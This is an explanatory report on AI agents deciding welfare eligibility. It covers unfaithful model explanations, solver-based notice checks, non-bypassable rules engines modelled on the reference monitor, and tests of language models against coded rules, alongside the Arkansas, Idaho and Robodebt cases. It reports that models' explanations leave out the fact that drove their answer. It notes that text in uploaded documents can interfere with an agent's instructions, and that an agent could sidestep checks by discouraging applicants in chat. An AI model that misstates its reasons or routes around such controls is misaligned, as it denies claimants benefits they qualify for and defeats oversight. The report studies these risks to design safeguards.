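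A model's explanation can also leave out an ordinary fact of the case that affected its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how much each fact in a medical exam question affected the answers of several models. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, about three times that of the next most influential fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and often cited facts that had mattered much less.

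*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, gives evidence that models' explanations do contain real information about how they decide. A second model was better at predicting how the first would answer a changed version of a question after reading the first model's explanation. That explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. This is useful to someone studying a model over thousands of cases, but less useful to the home care worker, who needs to know whether the reason in her own letter is the real one.

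None of these experiments used real benefit claims, and several tested models that are now old, so their percentages don't apply to an agency's system. An agency could still use their method by running the same file through its agent with and without a fraud flag, or with one address and then with three. If the decision changes and the letter still cites only income, the letter has left out part of the cause.

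### Checking a notice with a logic solver

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's tool tests whether the reasons in a notice are consistent with the law. It does this in three steps, without looking inside the system that made the decision.

**Turning the rules into logic.** They split California's CalFresh rules into separate provisions and extracted the important nouns and verbs, such as "gross income" and "exceeds". From these they built a fixed vocabulary, merging terms with nearly the same meaning. OpenAI's o1 model then rewrote each provision in that vocabulary as a logical rule, which the tool stored with its section number. The rule for the man in San Diego was:

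gross income > limit for household size → not eligible (section 63-409.111)

The tool restated the explanation in the county's notice as claims in the same vocabulary. These were that the man was ineligible and that his gross income was over the limit for one person. The researchers added the facts of the case from the record of his appeal.

The researchers gave the rule, the claims and the facts to a solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of statements all true at once. The notice passed because an income of $2,678.41, a limit of $2,082 and a finding of "not eligible" can all be true under the rule. When the researchers changed only the finding, to "eligible", the solver found no solution. It then returned a small group of statements that could not all be true, including the rule, which the stored section number identified as 63-409.111.

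Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested whether a tool could tell consistent decisions from contradictory ones. They used 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and paired each with a version whose outcome they had reversed, which made 100 tests. The tool's accuracy was about 0.98 overall. All its errors were in the student cases, where its accuracy was 0.90.

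The tool was less accurate at naming the provision in conflict, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. F1 reflects both whether the tool named the right provision and how many wrong ones it named. Naming the right provision and two wrong ones every time would score 0.50, so on income a lawyer might have to read several sections before finding the relevant one.

### What the 50 cases show

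The tool can translate a simple notice into logic and detect contradictions in it, but the reversed cases were easy. A notice that says "we approved your claim because your income is too high" is obviously absurd, and a much simpler program could flag it by comparing the outcome with the type of reason. Agencies' actual mistakes are usually less obvious, such as omitting a child or applying last year's limit. The closest real example is Mezquita's notice, which contradicted the law it cited. The solver might well have caught that if it had been given the date she gave birth, but the study did not test notices containing real agency errors.

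A second difficulty is that the tool needs facts the notice may not contain. The San Diego notice had no figures, and the tool could check it only because the appeal had produced them. Its "consistent" verdict therefore applied to the notice and the appeal record together, while the man had only the notice. Before an appeal, an agency would have to run the tool on its own records, which may be wrong. In A.V.'s case in Florida, a notice that cited the state's figures would have passed the check, even though the state had left two people out of the household.

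Consistency is also a low standard. A notice passes if nothing in it conflicts with the rules, even when it contains too little to justify the decision. For example, a notice might refuse a disabled woman because of her income without mentioning her disability. If nobody has entered the disability, the solver finds no conflict.

The reversed version offers a stricter check, though the researchers used it only to test their tool. If "not eligible" is consistent with the rules and facts and "eligible" is not, the rules and facts require the denial. An agency could demand both results before sending a notice. It would first have to encode every exception, because the income rule above has none for households with an elderly or disabled member. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say their rules are not a complete statement of the law, and they do not offer the tool as a replacement for legal judgment.

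Even the stricter check can't show what caused the denial. If one agent denied the home care worker benefits because of her income and another because of her three addresses, but both wrote the same letter, the solver would give both letters the same result.

### Writing the notice from the decision trace

The alternative to asking a model for its reasons is to have a rules engine make the decision and store a decision trace, a record of which rules it applied to which facts, in what order and with what result. A fixed template then turns that record into the letter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithful explanations require separating the decision from its explanation, as this design does.

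It makes the first two properties easier to secure. Whoever codes a rule attaches its section number. Someone, such as a lawyer, must still check that the section exists and matches the rule, but only once per rule instead of for every letter. The section number should also be stored in the rule's own record, not in a separate table like Florida's, so that the letter can cite only a rule that the engine applied.

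The trace guarantees that the cited provision supports the denial only if the coded rules and the recorded facts are both right, because the engine worked out the result from them. If the agency has recorded six people instead of eight, the trace will reproduce that mistake.

The largest gain is in the fourth property. When the trace shows that the home care worker failed the income test, that failure produced the denial, and no hidden preference about her addresses could have changed the result at that stage. This holds only for the steps after the facts are recorded. If an agent decided that she and her flatmate were one household, the trace starts with "household of four" and doesn't record why the agent thought so. The agency can store the interview answer that the agent relied on, which lets a person check the conclusion but doesn't prove what led to it. The trace also doesn't show why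 the agency chose to examine her claim closely.

The engine also has to keep checking after the first failed test. In Arunkumar's simplified version of the SNAP rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that led to a denial had at least two independent reasons. These figures don't show how common such denials are among real applicants. To help someone qualify, the letter has to name at least one fact she can change from each independent reason.

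An agency may want a language model to put the trace into plainer words. That brings back some of the risk, though much less if the model has the full record. When Arunkumar gave three smaller models every reason for a denial, 95 percent of their explanations included enough facts to reverse it, and measurement errors may explain some of the rest. A stronger model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 97 to 58 percent when it had the decision but not the rules, and to 15 percent on public housing. The agency could also compare each draft with the trace before sending it, perhaps with a solver like Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's, and hold back any letter that omits a reason or changes a figure.

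## Eligibility rules an agent cannot bypass

A decision trace gives the real reason for a denial only if the rules engine made the decision. If an agent can also close the home care worker's case or send her a refusal on its own, the trace may not explain why she was denied. The other half of the proposed safeguard prevents the agent from doing either.

A non-bypassable rule is one that software outside the agent enforces on every decision before the decision takes effect. The agent may read the rule and propose a decision under it, but it can't change the rule, skip it, or act on a decision that fails it.

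### Other ways to hold an agent to a rule

Suppose an agency wants to check whether a member is 60 or over before it refuses any household for excess income, because households with an older member skip one of the income tests. An agent proposes a refusal without checking.

| Method | How the agency applies it | What happens to the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction in a prompt | It tells the agent to check everyone's age before refusing a household. | It goes out. |
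| Check after the event | A reviewer samples last month's refusals and looks for missing ages. | It goes out, and the reviewer may find it later. |
| Human sign-off | A caseworker reads each proposed refusal and approves or rejects it. | It goes out unless the caseworker notices the gap. |
| Non-bypassable rule | A separate program blocks any refusal that lacks a finding on age. | It does not go out. |

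A model may follow an instruction in its prompt nearly every time, but when it doesn't, nothing stops the denial. Applicants' documents reach the model as text, just as the agency's instructions do, so a sentence in an uploaded letter can interfere with those instructions. Reviewing denials afterward, as USDA does by sampling SNAP denials, can reveal that an agent keeps making the same mistake, but by then the family has gone without the money. Human sign-off prevents a wrong denial only if the caseworker reads the case carefully enough to notice the error.

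Vendors often recommend combining several of these safeguards. A guide by Tecla, a company that supplies software engineers, suggests a prompt that forbids final determinations, a gatekeeper that limits the agent to evaluating and drafting, a caseworker's approval of every determination, and an output check to "block any recommendation that can't show the eligibility rule it applied". An agent could pass that check by naming a plausible rule that it had never applied. The guide is marketing material, and it names no agency that uses the arrangement and gives no test results. It also attributes Michigan's false fraud findings to the lack of a human check rather than to the rules, although a rule that treated silence as fraud would have been wrong even if a person had applied it.

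### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that nothing can avoid comes from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It feared that someone with a legitimate account would write a program to reach files he wasn't cleared to see. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the solution that a panel of specialists found most promising, which they called a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

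- nobody can tamper with it;
- it always runs;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how a system can fail to meet them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with the memory check off. That made the operating system part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify.

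Benefit systems can have similar gaps. A month-end program that closes every case with an overdue form can end someone's benefits without applying the eligibility rules, and so can a screen where an administrator types in a denial code. An agent that can use either one can bypass the rules engine, however good the engine is.

The size requirement is harder to meet, because a program that covers Tennessee's more than 40 Medicaid categories will never be small. One answer is to separate the rules engine from a short release program that checks only that a proposed decision came from the engine and has a complete trace. People can test the release program thoroughly even if they can't test the engine that way. Those tests would show that no denial bypasses the engine, but not that the engine applies the law correctly.

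In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle "complete mediation", which requires the system to check every access to every object. They were wary of saving the result of an earlier check because the user's permissions might have changed since. A household's eligibility for benefits can also change after a check. For example, the engine finds a household ineligible on Monday, the mother reports a new baby on Wednesday, and the denial letter goes out on Friday. The release program should therefore run the engine again just before it sends a denial.

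Benefits software should issue no denial unless it has established the grounds for one. This reverses another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should refuse access unless it has grounds to allow it. They reasoned that people quickly detect a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed. But wrongful denials of benefits often do go unnoticed. Chianne D. withdrew her request for a hearing without knowing that she still qualified for Medicaid. An agency that copied the original principle would refuse everyone whose file did not prove that they were eligible. Under the reversed rule, if the engine crashes or a file goes missing, a new applicant has to wait, but a current recipient keeps her benefits.

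### The design in six steps

Applied to a benefits agency, these principles lead to the following design:

1. The agent extracts facts from the application and documents, and attaches a source to each. For a wage, it records the amount, the employer, the pay date and the page it came from. The engine treats a fact with no source, or with two sources that disagree, as missing.
2. The rules engine tests every route to eligibility, even after one has failed.
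3. The engine returns one of three results: eligible, ineligible or undetermined.
4. If the result is undetermined, the agent requests the missing fact from the household or looks for it in records it may search. If it can't get the fact, the case goes to a caseworker. The software never turns a missing fact into a denial.
5. The release program issues a denial only with a complete decision trace. The trace must contain a failed condition for every route, the provision and version behind each condition, and the source of each fact. The program writes the notice from that trace.
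6. The agent has no other way to write to the case record. It can submit facts, but only the release program's account can record a decision or send a notice, and only the staff who maintain the rules can change them.

The sixth step applies "least privilege", Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. These limits have to cover letters and messages as well as the database, because someone who receives a refusal by email will probably believe it, even if the agency has not recorded one.

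The three results follow from a simple calculation. The engine scores each condition 1 if the facts meet it, 0 if they fail it, and ½ if a necessary fact is missing. Then:

score of a route = the lowest score among its conditions

score of the claim = the highest score among its routes

A claim is eligible if it scores 1, ineligible if it scores 0, and undetermined if it scores ½. A single failed condition therefore rules out a route to eligibility even if other facts are missing.

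This calculation sometimes leads to unnecessary questions. Suppose one route is for households with an older member, another is for households without one, and an applicant's income is low enough for both. If the file has no ages, both routes score ½ and the claim is undetermined, even though she qualifies either way. A better engine would ask only if some possible answer could change the result, which a logic solver can check.

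### One household, three outcomes

Suppose the home care worker's mother has moved in, and the family of four buys and cooks food together. The mother has no income. The application is missing her date of birth and an answer to the question about disability.

The agent finds two pay stubs of $1,800 each for the month, so gross income is $3,600. After a fifth of earnings ($720) and $300 for high housing costs, net income is $2,580. To keep the example short, assume that the program has only two routes, with a gross limit of $3,500 and a net limit of $2,700. (These are invented figures.)

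| Route | Condition | Recorded fact | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary household | Gross income of $3,500 or less | $3,600 | 0 |
| Ordinary household | Net income of $2,700 or less | $2,580 | 1 |
| Household with an older or disabled member | Someone is 60 or over, or disabled | Missing | ½ |
| Household with an older or disabled member | Net income of $2,700 or less | $2,580 | 1 |

The ordinary route scores 0 and the other scores ½, so the claim is undetermined, and the agent asks for the mother's date of birth and whether anyone in the household has a disability. An engine that treated a blank as a "no" would have refused the family for being $100 over the gross limit.

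If the mother turns out to be 61, the second route scores 1 and the release program approves the claim.

If she is 54 and nobody is disabled, both routes score 0. The release program finds a failed condition on each route and sends a denial. The notice cites the $3,600, the two pay stubs, the $3,500 limit, and the finding that nobody in the household is disabled or at least 60.

If the family doesn't reply, the case goes to a caseworker, who might phone them or find the mother's birth date in an old Medicaid file. The caseworker may still close the claim for missing proof, but then a person has made the procedural denial.

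This protection takes staff time because caseworkers must handle every undetermined claim that the agent can't resolve. The 30-day limit for SNAP decisions still applies to those claims, and the federal share of administrative costs is falling. An agency under that pressure may be tempted to let the software close unanswered cases after ten days, which would bring back the automatic procedural denial.

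### From the British Nationality Act to rules as code

Rules engines of this kind are much older than decision agents. Thorne McCarty's TAXMAN, a program for reasoning about tax law, existed by 1977. In 1986 Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They had translated a large part of the 1981 Act, which defines who is a British citizen, into Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes rules of the form "this is true if these conditions are true", and the computer works out what follows. They thought statutes were suited to being written as rules because many mainly define legal terms and relationships.

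The program used negation as failure, a shortcut that treats anything the program can't prove as false. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, records the group's defence that legislation often lists every case in which a condition holds. That is a good reason to assume that a statute's list of routes is complete, but not that an applicant's file is. For example, under a simplified rule, a child born in Britain is a citizen if one of her parents is. If nobody has entered her parents' nationality, a program that treats "unknown" as "false" will classify her as a non-citizen. The third result in the six-step design prevents this kind of mistake.

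The group's program left vague terms such as "good character" to its user, who confirmed whether the condition was met. A benefits engine can do the same with terms that call for judgment.

Other projects followed, mostly in Europe, according to Tiscornia (1995) in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*. One was Esplex, developed in Florence. Rules as code is the more recent practice of writing legislation or policy in a form that a computer can execute. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports that governments have backed such work in New Zealand, France and Germany since 2020. The Imperial group coded an Act that Parliament had already passed, whereas rules as code encourages officials to write the computable version while they draft the law. In principle, a drafter who finds that a clause can't be coded because it has two meanings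 can still rewrite it.

The tools in these programmes often represent law as a decision tree, which people can build without programming. Trees become unwieldy as exceptions accumulate, because ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations. Rules written as logic are more compact, and a solver can search them for contradictions or for routes to eligibility that nobody could satisfy.

### Testing language models against a rules engine

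An agency may wonder why it needs a separate engine if a language model can read the rules and apply them correctly. Simpson and two colleagues tested whether a model can do this, using 225 scenarios. All three are affiliated with Aethis, which sells the engine in the comparison. For each scenario, they gave a model the text of the rules and the applicant's details in structured fields, and asked whether the person was eligible.

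The scenarios came from two requirements for British citizenship (56 on knowledge of life in the UK and 43 on English), an invented law on spacecraft crews (68) and an invented construction insurance policy (58). The leading models they tested made no mistakes on the citizenship rules. They did worse on the spacecraft law, which has exceptions to its exceptions:

- A: a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence.
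- B: anyone aged 60 or over is exempt from A.
- C: that exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- D: anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt from A in every case.

The requirement is therefore satisfied if A, or (B and not C), or D.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant on all three attempts. It judged 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly, and its seven mistakes were all rejections of people who qualified. A benefits agent would make the same kind of mistake if it refused a household because of its gross income and overlooked the exemption for older members.

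Simpson and colleagues then ran each of the seven missed scenarios ten more times, and the model got none of the 70 trials right. If it had the same chance *p* of success each time, the probability of 70 failures would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁰. That falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 4.2 percent, so the true chance was probably no higher. Taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped.

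They also tried to fix the problem with a prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now made 20 wrong approvals, including some for applicants with 499 flight hours where the law required 500. Its score fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. This shows that an instruction aimed at one error can cause others, although the result comes from only one prompt, and the planned tests of three others had not been run by July 2026.

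A month later, in April, most of the original failures had gone. With the same prompt, the model sold as Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 scenarios right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had already scored 68 on the spacecraft law, rose from 56 of 58 to 58 on the insurance policy. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies changed the models without announcing it. That seems plausible, though their test software had produced errors before. An earlier version of the paper scored GPT-5.3 at 3 out of 11 because the software had cut off some of its answers, and the corrected score was 7.

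The engine scored 225 out of 225, but this was almost guaranteed because Simpson and colleagues judged every answer against the same coded rules that the engine runs. The score shows that the program applies its rules consistently, but not that the rules match the law. For the insurance scenarios, an author who is not a lawyer wrote the expected answers. On 20 harder insurance scenarios, the engine again matched all the expected answers, as did GPT-5.4 when the researchers set it to reason briefly before answering. Three other model configurations got 18 or 19.

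For a more independent comparison, Simpson and colleagues used 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks that other researchers built. These cases are in ordinary prose, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 first extracted the facts and the engine then applied the rules.

| System | Correct out of 949 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 extracts the facts, engine decides | 900 | 94.8% |
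| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 | 92.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 | 62.7% |

GPT-5.4's low score was due more to the prompt than to the model. On one task it answered "yes" to almost everything when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, its accuracy rose from 54 to 93 percent.

The fairest comparison is between Sonnet alone and Sonnet with the engine. The engine added 29 correct answers, 21 of them on three tasks the researchers had picked because they suited it. On one, about a clause in loan agreements, Sonnet got 16 of 27 right alone and 27 of 27 with the engine. On the six tasks they drew at random, the engine added only eight correct answers in 850 cases, which could easily be due to chance. Those six tasks mostly involved classifying a single clause, so the engine had little logic to apply.

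Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, and a strong model may now apply rules like these as accurately as an engine does. The better argument for the engine is that it stays the same until the agency changes it. An agency can test its coded rules in March and rely on them in April, and it can rerun its old test cases before a changed rule goes live. A model can change while its name stays the same, so earlier tests don't assure the agency that the model still applies the rules correctly.

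### Agents that question applicants

Simpson and colleagues' scenarios supplied all the facts, but real applicants leave gaps, and someone has to ask the right questions. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) studies this task with a test called BeNYfits, which covers 82 programs in New York City, including tax credits, housing help and child care. An agent receives the requirements in plain English and questions a simulated applicant, played by another language model that has a description of the household. The agent asks one question at a time and then states which programs the household qualifies for.

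Toles and colleagues built an agent called ProADA that decides eligibility by running a program rather than through conversation. Before the dialogue starts, a language model writes a short program for each benefit's rules. The program first runs on an empty record and stops with an error as soon as it needs a fact that isn't there. The agent then asks about that fact, as in the fourth step of the design, converts the reply into a value the program accepts, stores it, and runs the program again. This repeats until the program can return an answer.

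The F1 score here measures how well an agent identified the programs each household qualified for. GPT-4o, reasoning in writing before each step, scored 35.7 out of 100, slightly below the 36.3 for random guessing. With ProADA, the same model scored 55.6 and needed about the same number of questions, an average of 16.5 compared with 15.8 without it. The best result without ProADA was 42.2, from Llama 3.1 70B.

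That is a clear improvement, but 55.6 is far too low for deciding claims. ProADA with GPT-4o recognised only 39 percent of the programs people qualified for in a set of households chosen to cover as many different combinations of circumstances as possible. Its overall accuracy on that set was 63.3 percent. One of the researchers did the agent's job on 39 of the same cases and reached 89.7 percent.

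One problem was that a model wrote the rules and nobody checked them before use, so a mistake in the code affected every conversation that relied on it. The agent also lost track of which family member it was asking about, and it couldn't recover if the applicant answered "I don't know". In the six-step design, that answer would send the case to a caseworker.

The models are now old, the GPT-4o tests ran only once, and the requirements came from summaries instead of the full regulations. A newer model would probably do better. Toles and colleagues advise against using AI as the "final determiner" at any step because of the harm errors cause.

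A questioning agent can also get around the release program without touching the case record. If it tells the home care worker in a chat that she probably doesn't qualify, she may never apply, which would leave no denial for the agency to check and no notice for her to appeal. The sixth step should therefore also require the agent to pass on only eligibility results that come from the engine, and to tell everyone that they may apply anyway.

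### A wrong fact, correctly processed

Suppose the home care worker accidentally uploads one of her pay stubs twice, and the agent counts it as a third payment. Her gross income becomes $5,400, and her net income after deductions is $4,020. That is over the $2,700 limit, so both routes fail whatever her mother's age, and the agent doesn't ask about her mother. The release program finds a complete trace, and the denial goes out with the right provisions, a source for every fact and correct arithmetic.

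Every part of the design has worked as intended, yet a family that may well qualify gets no benefits. But the notice lists three payments, two with the same date, so the applicant may spot the mistake.

Simpson and colleagues' results show the same dependence on the facts. Sonnet and the engine together made 49 errors on LegalBench, 46 of them on the six randomly drawn tasks. They note that on tasks with only one clause to apply, the engine's accuracy reflects the accuracy of the model that extracts the facts.

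Software can catch some wrong facts. A test for two payments with the same employer, date and amount would have flagged the duplicate stub. Before sending a denial, the release program could also require a second source for each fact that decided the outcome, or a second reading by someone who hadn't seen the first. This would apply what Saltzer and Schroeder called "separation of privilege", the principle behind a bank deposit box that needs two keys. If the two sources or readings disagreed, the claim would be undetermined. This works less well when both share a weakness. Two language models may misread the same blurred scan in the same way, and a wage database may be months out of date, as it was for A.V.'s parents in Florida. A second reading also wouldn't reveal people missing from the file, like the two left out of A.V.'s household.

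In 1972, Anderson acknowledged a similar limit of reference monitors, which rely on other safeguards to ensure that the system has correctly identified its users. An eligibility engine likewise relies on someone to establish correctly who lives together, what they earn and what they share.

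## When the coded rule is wrong, unlawful or needs judgment

The engine relies just as heavily on the people who write its rules. If they misstate the law, or if the agency's policy is unlawful, a program that no agent can bypass will apply the mistake to everyone, even when the facts in the file are right. Where the law requires an official to use judgment, there may be no correct rule to write.

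### Arkansas's home care algorithm

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for disabled and elderly people to have help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help to allow. Then the state gave that decision to an algorithm. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that paid care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition hadn't changed.

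A nurse still visited each year, but now worked through 286 questions on a computer, according to a Guardian article that the AI Incident Database republished. The algorithm used about 60 of the answers. It sorted people into levels of need, much like a flowchart, and the state gave each level a standard number of hours. For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one of a handful of questions meant dozens fewer hours a month. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

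About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the program faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban. The state said that many others gained hours. De Liban told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

De Liban's federal lawsuit showed that mistakes in the software had caused some of the cuts. One plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, was 90. During the trial, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the researcher whose group had designed the algorithm, to work out her level of need from her assessment. Fries did so, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state restored her hours.

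The company that ran the software had installed a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes problems, and had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that the errors lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Fries later estimated that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19 percent of people on the program, though he disputed that it was an error, since New York used the same version. The company accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was its own mistake.

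A better notice would not have revealed that mistake. In late 2016 the federal judge, D. Price Marshall, ordered the state to explain each reduction as specifically as it reasonably could, referring to the person's assessment, her level of need and the algorithm. The state began listing which answers had changed since the previous year, and then cut people's hours again. Someone with cerebral palsy could read such a list, agree with every answer on it, and still not know that the program had mishandled her diagnosis.

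### Whether the algorithm was law

Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court in January 2017, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reported. An administrative hearing officer had already overturned the cut to Ledgerwood's hours, but this suit concerned how the state had adopted the algorithm. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let people comment before adopting it. Arkansas had published a proposal, but the notice didn't mention that a computer would replace the nurses' judgment.

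Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the cuts for the seven plaintiffs, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November. The plaintiffs alleged that they had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. Four days later the state issued an emergency rule to keep using it. Griffen blocked that rule too and held the agency in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of his order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

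So even flawless code would not have applied the law in Arkansas at that point. A release program that blocked any decision that didn't match the algorithm would have enforced a method the state had no authority to use.

The state replaced the system in 2019. De Liban's account of the following years, also called *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, says the new system found 30 percent of the people on the program ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. The agency paid $460,000 in 2023 to settle a suit over those cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

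### Idaho's spreadsheet

Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. In 2012, some budgets fell by more than 30 percent without explanation. Ritchie Eppink, a legal aid lawyer, asked the state how it had calculated them, and it answered that the method was a trade secret. Eppink told a US Senate committee that the state then disclosed, under a court order, a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells (Eppink 2023, *AI in Government*).

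A state employee had derived the formulas statistically from people's past spending and assessment scores. He used only the 733 of 3,512 records that he considered complete and reliable, and these underrepresented one of the state's most populous regions. The federal court ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the formulas were so unreliable that they violated due process. It found that they would never produce an adequate budget for about 15 percent of people.

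The state had turned a statistical estimate of what people would spend into a fixed limit. Nobody had misread a statute, and the spreadsheet applied the limit exactly. A notice could have cited the formula and every score used in it without disclosing that the state had thrown out four-fifths of its data.

### Writing the rules with a language model

Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits. She found that results departed from the law when legal requirements were wrongly translated into program logic. Lawsuits are not a fair sample, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. The legal scholar Danielle Citron found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system in the mid-2000s. Some of these rules led the state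 to deny Medicaid to pregnant women.

Language models might make it faster to translate policy into code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises experiments that Georgetown University researchers and their partners ran from June 2024 to February 2025 on SNAP and Medicaid policies in seven states.

In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in a template of eligibility rules that the researchers had prepared by hand. Without the policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right in any state, but all of the citizenship and work requirements. Evidently it could reproduce the rules that states share but not the ones that vary. Congress has since changed SNAP's work requirements, so a model relying on 2024 training data would now get those wrong too. Giving GPT-4o the policy documents largely corrected the limits.

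In a separate test, GPT-4o summarised policy documents accurately but often left things out. Such omissions are dangerous in an eligibility engine, because it will refuse everyone who needs a missing exemption even if every line of its code is correct.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write the eligibility program itself, in three ways:

| Approach | Did the program run? | Were its results right? |
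| --- | --- | --- |
| A simple prompt with an excerpt of the policy | Yes, unstably | No |
| A detailed prompt that addressed the earlier faults | Yes, more reliably | Partly |
| A chain from summary to outline to code | No | No |

Mistakes in the summary carried over into the outline and then the code. Newer models would almost certainly do better than GPT-4o did. The researchers sensibly want people to review whatever a model writes, but a reviewer reading code will spot a wrong number more easily than a missing exemption. Running the program on old appeal decisions would help, since many of them depended on an exemption that somebody had overlooked.

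### How Robodebt worked

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid social security benefits, and the software did what officials intended.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The Robodebt scheme compared the two sets of records. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy with payslips or bank statements, the software divided the tax office figure evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. Officials had used averages before Robodebt, but they had also asked employers for records instead of requiring recipients to find them.

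Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings over A$100. (The real rates were different.) A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. She then works for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and claims nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| During the 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
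| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the scheme would demand A$5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported that Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court thought this should have been "obvious" to the government.

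Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice faced a demand for more than A$14,000. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives.

### A citation for every debt

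The government could have printed a full citation on each of these notices. The woman's notice would have cited the income test for her benefit and section 1223 of the Social Security Act 1991, which makes an overpayment a debt. It would have stated her earnings as A$26,000, cited the tax office record as the source, and shown the calculation A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000. The provisions exist, and the record and the division are both correct.

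The arithmetic would have shown her A$1,000 of earnings in a fortnight when she had no job, so she would have known what was wrong. But she would still have had to prove it, perhaps with payslips from an employer she had left years earlier.

An automated check on the notice would have caught the problem only if someone had coded the Act itself, with its separate income figure for each fortnight. A check built from the agency's operating rules would have included averaging, and every notice would have passed. If the rules layer in the proposed safeguard had been built from those same rules, it would have stopped an agent from skipping the averaging, even if the agent had noticed that the woman was unemployed at the time.

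### From the concession to the latest settlement

In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought over a debt of about A$2,750. The court declared the demand invalid by consent, because averaged income could not prove that she owed the money. The same reasoning applied to every debt based only on averaging, although the orders covered only hers. The government promised refunds the following year.

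Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, for the interest people had lost, and the government agreed not to pursue the invalid debts. In press reports, the value of the whole package ranges from A$1.2 billion to A$1.8 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. Murphy was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

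A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its July 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out the need to change the law.

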